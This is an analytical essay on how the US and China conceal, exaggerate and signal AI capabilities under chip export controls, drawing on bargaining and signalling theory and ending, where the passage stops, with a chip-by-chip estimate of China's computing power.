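# How states hide and advertise their AI capabilities, and how rivals can judge the truth

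## What states hide and advertise about AI

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced computer chips to China, and both governments are determined not to fall behind in artificial intelligence (AI). Each wants to know how good the other's AI systems are and how many chips support them, but this is hard to find out. Private companies build most of the systems, the chips sit in guarded data centres on several continents, and both governments and companies have reasons to hide some facts and publicise others. The evidence available to outsiders ranges from published models that anyone can test to rumours about smuggled servers, and much of it comes from people who benefit if outsiders believe it.

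### Frontier models, benchmarks and open weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best performance reached anywhere at the time, so a system that qualified in 2023 no longer does. The leading ones are large language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text and that developers have extended to conversation, programming and long chains of tasks on a computer. These programs work through their parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers, and more than a trillion in the largest models. Training sets the weights. The model predicts how a text continues, a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over trillions of words. Running the finished model is called inference. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular service gives hundreds of millions of answers, and each word in them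 takes another pass through the weights.

Almost all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a machine can do most of the multiplications side by side. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that the American company Nvidia first developed for video games, are well suited to this. They contain billions of transistors, and only a few companies can make them, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). They also need high-bandwidth memory, a scarce, fast kind of memory mounted beside the processor. Developers link thousands of chips to finish a training run in weeks or months. A country's stock of chips therefore roughly limits the models it can train and the number of people it can serve, although a skilled team gets much closer to that limit than a less skilled one.

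Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. A model's score depends on how many attempts it was allowed, which tools it could use and whether the questions were in its training data. A score that a company announces is therefore unverified until someone else repeats the test.

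A test is easiest to repeat on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, because anyone can run the model. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, and can test only the version offered there. Even tests of an open-weight model show only what that model can do, and the developer may have a better one.

### The H100-equivalent

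Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts instead convert each kind into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip from 2022) with the same peak computing speed. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American rules, has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so 100,000 H20s count as about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

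American regulators use a similar unit, total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million points on that scale. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is about 16,000 points per chip.

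Yet the H200 is the better chip because it has more and faster memory, which the unit does not measure. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each word of an answer, so a fast processor helps little if it spends its time waiting for them. The H20 is more capable than its headline numbers suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as a modified H100 with fewer cores, which Nvidia optimised for inference and memory bandwidth. Fifteen per cent is a fair figure for an H20 used in training, but too low for one that answers users' questions.

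Peak speed also doesn't measure how fast chips exchange data. To make the A800, an earlier model for China, Nvidia cut that rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which matters most when thousands of chips train one model. Peak speed leaves out differences in software too. Training on Chinese-made chips usually takes more time and engineering, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. Two countries with equal totals in H100-equivalents can therefore differ noticeably in AI capability, and judging those totals requires knowing which chips went into them and what their owners use them for.

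### The American controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). According to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), the US extended the controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips in October 2023 and to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, then required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Washington approved H20 sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. A rule of January 2026 replaced the earlier presumption of denial with case-by-case review, and the government collects a 25% charge as an import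 tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. A rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China the same month.

### Four ways to manage what a rival sees

Developers and governments can withhold an AI capability. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full one. It released the full model that November. Until then, outsiders knew the full model existed because OpenAI had told them. A developer can also keep a model's existence secret, and then rivals do not know there is anything to estimate.

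Chinese laboratories are usually accused of understating the chips they use. The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of chips that intermediaries had dismantled overseas and brought into China. According to The Korea Times, Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the story "seems far-fetched". Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group, had built their latest models with Blackwell chips. If either claim is right, descriptions of the companies' hardware that omit those chips make the companies seem to need less computing power than they do. Neither claim is established, and DePue's rests on his own research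 and comes from a former employee of a competitor.

AI capabilities are easy to exaggerate. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk with a person in real time about drawings and objects on a table, but the company had given the model still images and typed prompts. States can do the same with higher stakes. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that an adversary can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that other countries may then spend heavily to copy something nobody has. Part of the trouble is that a demonstration shows only the cases its makers picked, whereas a foreign attaché can count the launchers at a missile site.

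The remaining behaviour is to reveal a real capability at a chosen moment. DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration. The capability was real, since anyone could download the weights, but the date alone does not show whether someone chose it for political effect. Analysts tend to confuse whether a model is good with whether its release was timed, so they doubt a good model because the date is suspicious, or assume the date was planned because the model is impressive.

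### Denial and deception

Denial means keeping true information from a rival, while deception means giving the rival false information or a false impression. A laboratory that owns 50,000 advanced chips practises denial if it publishes no figure and deception if it claims to own 10,000. Withholding a model is normally denial, and exaggeration is always deception. Understating can be either, and much of it falls between the two. For example, a company may truthfully report the chips it used for one training run and let readers wrongly assume those are all it owns. This is deception if the company meant to mislead, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it did.

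Denial withholds evidence, and an analyst who notices the gap can widen the range of an estimate to allow for it. Deception adds false evidence, which can shift the whole estimate, so widening the range helps little. Analysts can guard against deception by checking claims against a source the deceiver does not control, such as comparing a company's own account of its chips with customs records. A well-timed display of a real capability is neither denial nor deception, but it can still mislead an audience that assumes one success is typical.

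### Whether a company or a state is acting

In each of these examples, a company acted. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that private firms lead much of the work in AI, that their incentives may differ from those of the state where they are based, and that some signals are unintentional. A start-up may release a strong model to win customers, without anyone instructing it to.

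The argument over chip sales shows how commercial motives get into statements about national capability. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that he also has a financial reason to think so; he has put China's AI market at $50 billion. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, holds that China will build its own chip industry regardless and that sales would give it a big boost in the meantime. His company competes with Chinese laboratories that would like those chips. These interests don't make either man wrong, but an analyst should not treat either forecast of Chinese progress as the American government's assessment.

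Nvidia called an alleged smuggling scheme involving DeepSeek far-fetched. A year later, after 11 hours of questioning, Huang admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports his defence that Nvidia did not know. The two statements are compatible, since the first was about one alleged scheme, but a company that earns money on every chip it sells has little reason to look for smuggled ones.

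Chinese companies were eager to buy American AI chips such as Nvidia's H200, but their government held back. Licensing data that a committee of the House of Representatives published in November 2026 list requests from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, of which Washington approved nearly 880,000. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports that the Chinese technology group Alibaba alone accounted for about 950,000 of the requested chips and got 75,000. Nvidia told its regulator in August 2026 that Beijing had restricted some H200 sales. The first deliveries, to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, went through under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. It would therefore be wrong to read Beijing's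 reluctance as proof that Chinese laboratories no longer needed Nvidia, or Alibaba's demand as national policy.

The line between companies and the state is blurry. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese industrial policy obscures which bodies are military and which are civilian, and requires firms in strategic sectors to work with a partner that has government ties. The American government takes a quarter of the money from H200 sales, so it has a stake in them too. One workable test is to ask what the company would have done without government involvement. Observers can learn much about the state only from behaviour that goes beyond this, or from acts that only a government can perform, such as refusing an import licence.

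### Who is watching

Intelligence agencies draw on the widest range of sources, but they have also made the most notorious errors. In the late 1950s leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. But the US intelligence estimate of 1961 credited the Soviet Union with four such missiles, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the government had sidelined dissenters in the Army and Navy.

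Export control officials have the narrower task of finding out where a given chip went and who uses it. They depend partly on inspections, which the host government can obstruct. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in October 2022 that it would put a foreign company on its Unverified List if the company's government had blocked a check for 60 days. This punishes the company but leaves officials without that information.

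Rival laboratories are the best judges of a model because they can run it themselves and know what such results normally cost. But they also have a competitive interest in what governments believe about the other laboratories.

Investors react fastest to a company's announcements, and are often the audience the company has in mind. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the Chinese company Huawei announced it had brought forward the launch of its next AI chip by nine months, to early 2027. A Chinese customer could take that as a reason to wait for Huawei's chip, and an Nvidia shareholder could see it as a threat to sales. An official in Washington might see a sign that export controls were failing, or a boast that nobody could check before the chip appeared.

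## Working out what a state gains by hiding or showing

An analyst who knows whether a rival gains by looking strong or weak can guess whether its claims will overstate or understate its capabilities. Scholars of war have studied these incentives since the Cold War, mostly for armies and missiles. Much of their reasoning applies to AI, but they usually assume that a state decides what to show, and in AI a company often does.

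### Why rivals don't simply tell each other the truth

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when both sides lose something by fighting and could avoid the loss with a deal. In his example, two states dispute $100, and fighting costs each of them $20. If both think the odds of winning are even, each values war at $30 ($50 less $20), and both prefer any split that gives each side more than that. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80 and refuses anything less, so no split of the $100 satisfies both.

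Two rival states could compare what they know and find a deal, but each also wants the better share. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It may hide its strength if disclosure would expose it to attack or spoil a surprise. Fearon shows that under these conditions a rival learns nothing from an announcement that involves no expense or risk for the state making it. If the rival demanded less from any state that claimed to be strong, every state would make the claim, including weak ones, and the rival would have to ignore it.

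Rivals can discount true statements as well as false ones. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Cheap talk isn't always worthless, however. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled threatened states that can arm, look for new allies or strike first, as well as give in or stand firm. In this model, cheap diplomatic talk can change what a rival believes about intentions, plausibly because such reactions can hurt the state making the threat. The same may hold for AI. If a Chinese boast about a new chip leads Washington to tighten export controls, the boast has hurt Beijing.

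### When a signal is informative

*Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an essay on the American political scientist's work, describes his distinction between signals, which an actor can send easily, and indices, which are features of its behaviour that are inherent to it or too hard to fake. A ministry's statement that its country leads in AI is a signal. A model that outsiders can download and run is closer to an index, because a laboratory can't publish a model it doesn't have.

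Signals can also become believable by being expensive, provided they are more expensive for the weak. Fearon's requirement is that a state with less strength or resolve might not want to send the signal. He lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, keeping troops abroad, and making public commitments that leaders would pay for at home if they proved false. Stated as a condition, a signal separates strong states from weak ones when

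strong state's cost < benefit of being believed strong < weak state's cost.

Suppose a state gains 10 from being seen as strong. Running a public AI service that answers millions of people a day entirely on domestically made chips costs a strong state 3 and a weak state 14. The strong state comes out 7 ahead. The weak state would lose 4, so it doesn't try, and an observer who sees the service can conclude that the state is strong. Publishing a roadmap, a list of future chips and their launch dates, costs either state about 1. Both come out about 9 ahead, so both publish one, and the observer can't tell from it which state is strong.

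An expensive signal isn't necessarily informative. If the service cost each state 9, both would gain 1 by running it, and the observer would again learn nothing. If the benefit rises from 10 to 20, perhaps because talks on chip sales begin next week, the weak state gains 6 by bluffing. If it falls to 2, even the strong state doesn't bother, so an observer shouldn't infer anything from its silence. A subsidy can also make bluffing worthwhile. If a government pays 5 of a weak company's 14, the company's cost falls to 9 and it gains 1 by pretending. The service is then evidence of how much the government wants to look strong.

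Beijing's reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 chips is weak evidence that China has good chips of its own. Refusing good chips should do little harm to a country that has its own and a great deal to one that doesn't, which would normally make refusal a credible sign of strength. But Beijing did admit some H200s, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad or, allegedly, smuggle them. Refusal would therefore have done less harm even if China still needed American chips. How weak the evidence is depends on how many chips Chinese companies got in these ways.

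An analyst will have only rough guesses for all three quantities, but these are often enough to rule out a signal. Fearon also warns that costly signals can make war more likely, since the convincing ones, such as mobilising troops, are often convincing because they are dangerous.

### Signals nobody meant to send

Costly signals differ in when the sender bears the cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands, where leaders incur a cost later if they break a public promise, from sinking costs, where they incur it at the start whatever happens next. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* adds two more types. Instalment costs are spread over future years, such as the cost of continually accounting for the chips in a data centre. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them. For example, a developer might recover its investment in AI models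 whose workings people can interpret.

CSET's researchers drew these four from the scholarly literature and applied them to three cases: military AI and autonomous weapons, the American government's promotion of AI that respects human rights and privacy, and companies' releases of large language models. Most of their examples signal intentions. A state that builds expensive facilities for testing AI shows that it takes testing seriously, but its rivals learn much less about how good its models are.

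The condition for an informative signal applies only when the sender cares what a rival will believe, and CSET warns that not all signals are intentional. A company may release a model to win customers at a cost that no government would accept just to impress another. Observers can still conclude that the company was able to build the model, whatever its motive.

Signals can also harm the state that sends them in ways it didn't intend. The American campaign for "democratic AI" risks alienating partners who don't share its values, and could lead to accusations of hypocrisy. Public and private messages can reinforce or contradict each other, and officials may misread both if they know little about the technology. Case studies like these show how signalling can go wrong, but not how often it does.

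### Why a strong state may prefer to look weak

In late November 1950 the American-led command in Korea believed that its force of over 440,000 faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops. China had actually moved more than 300,000 into North Korea. They had marched over mountain roads under camouflage, with orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. When General MacArthur attacked on 24 November, he ran into them and his offensive collapsed. It is odd that China hid its army, because it wanted to stop the Americans from taking over North Korea, and an army in plain view might have done that without a battle.

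*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) explains the choice with a model of two states dividing a prize. The first state makes a demand, and only it knows whether it is strong or weak. The second accepts or goes to war, and can buy more arms before fighting. The extra arms are worth buying only against a strong opponent. A strong state therefore wants to seem strong during the bargaining, to get a better deal, but weak if war comes, so that it fights an unprepared enemy.

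To illustrate the result, suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and extra arms cost the second state 25. A strong first state wins 80% of wars against an unprepared enemy and 40% against a prepared one. A weak first state wins 30% and 20%, respectively. Arming therefore lowers a strong opponent's chance of winning by 40 percentage points but a weak one's by only 10, so it is worthwhile if the second state thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to be strong. Suppose its initial estimate is 60%.

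Slantchev's solution gives a strong state two options that are equally good on average. It can demand 75, which reveals its strength and carries a 22% risk of war against a prepared enemy. Or it can demand 65, as a weak state would, and get it without a fight. With these numbers, it chooses 65 two times in three. Out of 100 first states, 60 are strong, and 40 of those make the same demand as the 40 weak ones. A rival who hears a demand for 65 should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the state is strong from 60% to only 50%. American officials in 1950 went much further, treating the lack of visible preparations as good evidence that China wouldn't fight.

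Strong states feign weakness less often when deception would help them more. If the strong state would win 90% of wars against an unprepared enemy instead of 80%, being unprepared is more dangerous for the rival. The rival therefore arms once it sees a 37.5% chance that the state is strong, and the strong state feigns weakness only two times in five. An analyst who concludes that a rival must be hiding something because hiding would be so valuable overlooks that the rival expects others to take precautions.

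The Korean case supports the theory only imperfectly. Slantchev concedes that his sketch leaves out domestic politics in both countries and that war may have been unavoidable by November, in which case China lost little by secrecy. He argues more generally that the logic holds wherever showing strength might provoke a response that weakens it. Export controls are one such response. They cost American companies sales, and Washington has more reason to accept those losses if it thinks Chinese laboratories are close behind and depend on American chips. A laboratory with plenty of those chips might therefore want to appear short of them.

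### Which secrets are worth keeping

Some capabilities stop working once a rival knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept its success secret because it feared the Soviet navy would adapt, for instance by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. But a capability that nobody knows about can't deter anyone, so secrecy also has a drawback.

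Green and Long suggest asking whether a rival that learned of the capability could easily counter it, and whether the owner has a substitute. They expect a state to hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter. CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, apparently fitted that description, although the account comes from East German intelligence. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. The interception method was useful but replaceable, and the Soviet air defence forces were too inflexible to change their procedures quickly.

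Green and Long's fuller version of the argument, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, rests mainly on a long case study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare, which supports both predictions. A single case is weak evidence, though, and historians know only about the secrets that eventually came out.

States can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real while apparently feeding it false details of the technology. The CIA concluded in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) argues that this kind of partial disclosure is often sensible, and that a weapon kept too secret may fail in use because nobody has practised with it. AI probably carries a similar risk, since a model that only a handful of people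 have used may have faults that nobody has found.

States can also use disclosure more aggressively. Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal part of a capability to provoke rivals into spending money on defences against something they only partly understand.

### Revealing a secret weapon in a crisis

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen (2024) and three colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. They built a mathematical model of a long rivalry between an aggressor and a defender, each unsure of the other's strength and each treating the other's gains as its own losses. They used a model rather than historical cases partly because states conceal and exaggerate so much that the historical record is a biased sample.

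They found three situations in which revealing makes sense. If one state is much stronger and its rival hasn't noticed, revealing a new weapon can replace a show of force, such as sending aircraft carriers, provided the rival's intelligence services see and understand it. If the two are evenly matched and the rival's leaders are gambling, perhaps because they feel their position is weakening, the defender can reveal a weapon to make them reconsider. And a state whose weapons are performing badly in another war can show off a new one to repair its reputation. Jensen expected Russia to do this more than the United States because of Russia's losses in Ukraine.

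These are deductions from the model's assumptions, which the CSIS team illustrated with scenarios such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. One weakness of the advice for evenly matched rivals is that it relies on leaders who have already misjudged the risks to reason calmly when they see the new weapon. Slantchev's model also counts against this advice, because a state that reveals its weapon and still ends up at war has given its enemy time to prepare. Which advice is better depends on how quickly the enemy could respond, one of Green and Long's questions.

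The CSIS finding about repairing a reputation is the most useful one for AI. A state visibly hurt by export controls has a strong motive to publicise a new chip or model, so it may follow bad news with a burst of confident announcements. An American company that has just lost ground to a Chinese competitor has the same motive.

### Applying the theory to AI

The table applies Green and Long's two questions to the kinds of cases described above and shows how easily a developer could fake each one.

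| Case | Can a rival counter it once it knows? | Can the owner replace it? | Expected choice | How easy is it to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden stock of controlled chips, as some allege of DeepSeek | Yes, by closing the supply route | Partly, through other intermediaries | Hide | Easy: a company with many chips can admit to few |
| A secret method of breaking into software | Yes, by repairing the flaws | Only if it can find new flaws | Hide, or show the effect alone | Hard, if the rival picks the target |
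| A strong model with published weights, such as DeepSeek's R1 | Not directly, though it can learn from the model or tighten controls | Yes, with the next model | Show | Hard: anyone can run it |
| A model announced but held back, such as OpenAI's full GPT-2 in 2019 | Partly, by building its own | Yes | Show results, hide the weights | Easy until outsiders test it |
| An early launch date for a chip, such as Huawei's | There is little to counter yet | Yes, with a later date | Show | Easy until the chip ships |
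| A staged demonstration, such as Google's Gemini video | There is nothing real to counter | Yes | Show | Easy |

A case that matches its expected choice doesn't prove a motive. The table would look the same if OpenAI had held back GPT-2 only because it feared misuse. But the pattern suggests where the public record will be thinnest. Developers have good reason to show general-purpose models, which a rival can't easily counter, and to hide smuggled chips and hacking tools, which a rival can. An estimate based only on public evidence will probably be too low on the hidden items, while the easily faked items in the lower half of the table could push it too high.

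### One country, several audiences

A Chinese developer has reasons to look weak. If American officials think it is short of chips, they have less reason to investigate its suppliers or tighten export controls, and American companies may feel less pressure to hurry. Fear of sabotage is another reason to keep quiet about a promising project. But the same developer needs customers, and it wants talented engineers to believe they can do their best work there. Its government has an interest in convincing Washington that the controls have failed and should be lifted, and in persuading other countries to buy Chinese systems. Holmes notes that people tend to side with likely winners, so a state competing for allies needs to look like one.

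A claim to have built an excellent model with very few chips suits all of these audiences at once. Customers and allies hear that the model is good, critics of the controls hear that they don't work, and enforcement officials hear that there is no large stock of chips to look for. The claim may be true, but it is so convenient that an analyst should check the model's quality and the number of chips separately. Anyone can test the quality if the developer publishes the weights, but a good result is not evidence that the developer used few chips.

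Americans have mixed motives too. The government wants rivals to believe the United States is well ahead, since that may deter them and attract allies. Officials who want money from Congress do better if the lead looks small, as those who warned of a missile gap did in the 1950s. The chip companies and laboratories that argue over export controls have reasons to play China's prospects up or down, and the laboratories also want investors to think nobody is close to catching them.

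Governments can try to keep these audiences apart. CSET notes that a state chooses whether to reveal a capability, how, and through which channel. It can brief an ally privately while saying nothing in public, or let a company boast to customers while diplomats complain about shortages. Keeping audiences apart is harder with AI than with a secret weapon, because a company's message to its customers is usually public and foreign officials read it too. When two messages from one country conflict, the one its sender sacrificed more to send deserves more weight. Alibaba's large request for American chips, for example, is better evidence of what Chinese companies needed than any official statement that China could do without them. But a buyer that expects regulators to cut its request may ask for more chips than it needs.

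## Counting chips that were bought legally or made at home

Alibaba's request for American chips shows what one company wanted, but a rival needs to know what China has. The most direct method is a supply-side estimate, a count of the chips a country has bought, made, smuggled and rented. The analyst estimates the number of each kind of chip, converts it to H100-equivalents and adds up the results:

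total = legal purchases + domestic production + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) does this sum chip by chip. The newsletter, which covers Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

### Legal purchases

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips of each kind it sells in China, so analysts estimate the numbers from its revenue. ChinaTalk took most of its figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing, uses executives' comments to investors to split it among chip types, and divides each part by an estimated price. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025. At about $11,400 each, that is roughly 400,000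 chips. But the prices reported that year are consistent with anything from $10,000 to $13,000 per chip, so the total could be anywhere from 350,000 to 460,000.

Outsiders have had one good chance to check this method, when Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. Its estimates for China are probably off by at least as much.

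| Chip | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (until October 2022) | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 22,000 |
| Total | 1,966,000 | | 463,000 |

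An A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit calculations a second and an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so each A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents. Chinese customers bought almost 2 million chips, but their combined peak speed equals that of fewer than half a million H100s. H20s make up three-quarters of the chips and about half of the computing power. H800s, which Nvidia sold for only about a year, make up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the computing power.

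ChinaTalk gives a range of 395,000 to 570,000 for this part of the count. Most of the doubt concerns the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and analysts have to guess how many went to China, which is less of a problem for the chips it designed for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.5 million H20s is close to what others reported. Analysts cited by Reuters put 2024 sales at about 1 million, and the 400,000 from spring 2025 bring the total to about 1.4 million. Klotz, in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent alone had collected about 1 million before the April 2025 ban.

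The AMD figure is less certain because Epoch AI says it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped the MI308X in large numbers, though leaving it out would lower the total by only 5%. ChinaTalk also doesn't account for chips that have worn out. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, so some of the A100s may no longer work.

H200s could change the total much more. ChinaTalk left them out because the orders were still waiting for approval. Each H200 counts as a full H100-equivalent, so 100,000 would raise the legal total by more than a fifth. Washington's approval of nearly 880,000 chips is only an upper limit on deliveries.

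### Which parts make the total uncertain

Legal purchases are the best-known part of ChinaTalk's count. The figures for all four parts, in thousands of H100-equivalents, are:

| Source of chips | Central estimate | Low | High | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 463 | 395 | 570 | 175 |
| Made in China | 904 | 560 | 1,100 | 540 |
| Smuggled | 452 | 194 | 1,345 | 1,151 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026 | 600 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
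| Total | 2,845 | 1,749 | 4,815 | 3,066 |

Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the central estimate but account for more than three-quarters of the width of the range. Even knowing Nvidia's legal sales exactly would narrow the range by only 6%.

ChinaTalk's range for the total matches the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high ones. The truth would lie near either end only if all four estimates were wrong by a lot in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But they may not be fully independent. For instance, companies that can smuggle chips easily have less need to rent them, so the errors would partly cancel out.

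ChinaTalk's companion analysis, which works back from the computing that Chinese AI services need, also produced an estimate of about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* then summarized the two results as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. That range is far too narrow because it reflects only the gap between two central estimates, which can easily be close by luck even when both have wide errors.

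A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader who commented on the count, offers another rough check. It put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. If the speech meant 16-bit calculations, of which an H100 does 0.989 petaflops, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones. This is weak support because Beijing has reasons to sound strong, but an official claim several times larger would be more worrying.

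### From wafer to finished chip

Huawei's chips account for more than three-quarters of the computing power in ChinaTalk's domestic total, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the stronger 910Cs. The rest comes from about ten companies, led by Alibaba's chip unit with an estimated 470,000 weaker chips.

Some of these companies publish useful numbers. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips meant for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 for data centres, and adds 25,000 from 2024, for a total of 135,000. ChinaTalk's figure is 170,000, but the difference changes the domestic total by only 1% because Cambricon is so small. For Huawei, however, Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts, who reconstruct the company's output from the manufacturing process.

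A factory called a foundry prints circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. The dies do the calculating. A packaging plant then mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with dense wiring. A 910B needs one die and four stacks of memory, while a 910C needs two dies and eight stacks. The finished output depends on whichever part runs out first:

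finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × share that survives packaging.

Many dies don't work. The share that do is called the yield. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. Wccftech's article *Mizuho* reports an estimate by the bank Mizuho that only about 30% of dies work at SMIC, the Chinese foundry that Huawei uses.

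Suppose SMIC gives Huawei 5,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C, roughly 665 square millimetres. At a yield of 30%, a year's wafers produce 1.44 million working dies. That is enough for 720,000 chips with two dies each, or 576,000 if a fifth are lost in packaging. At a yield of 50%, with the same packaging losses, those wafers produce 960,000 chips. SMIC needs no extra machines for this, so an analyst who watches only its factories and equipment could miss an increase of two-thirds.

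Huawei can also redesign the chip. Epoch AI reports in a 2026 study that the company cut the dies in its new Ascend 950 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably to improve yield. Under the same formula, a 30% yield for the larger die implies 48% for the smaller one, and each wafer produces roughly 70% more working silicon. But the new chip is weaker, with about half the peak speed of an H100, compared with nearly 80% for the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025), a former American official who helped design the chip controls, noted that Huawei's own roadmap showed this decline and took it as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. Huawei has good reasons to advertise progress and is unlikely to invent a weaker successor, so this part of the roadmap is more believable than its launch dates.

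Peak speed also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, ChinaTalk's figure of 650,000 910Cs equals about 390,000 H100s, not the roughly 500,000 implied by peak speed.

### Huawei's stockpiles of dies and memory

Many of the chips that Huawei sold as its own contain foreign parts. Export controls bar the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but Huawei ordered dies through a company called Sophgo, and TSMC made them.

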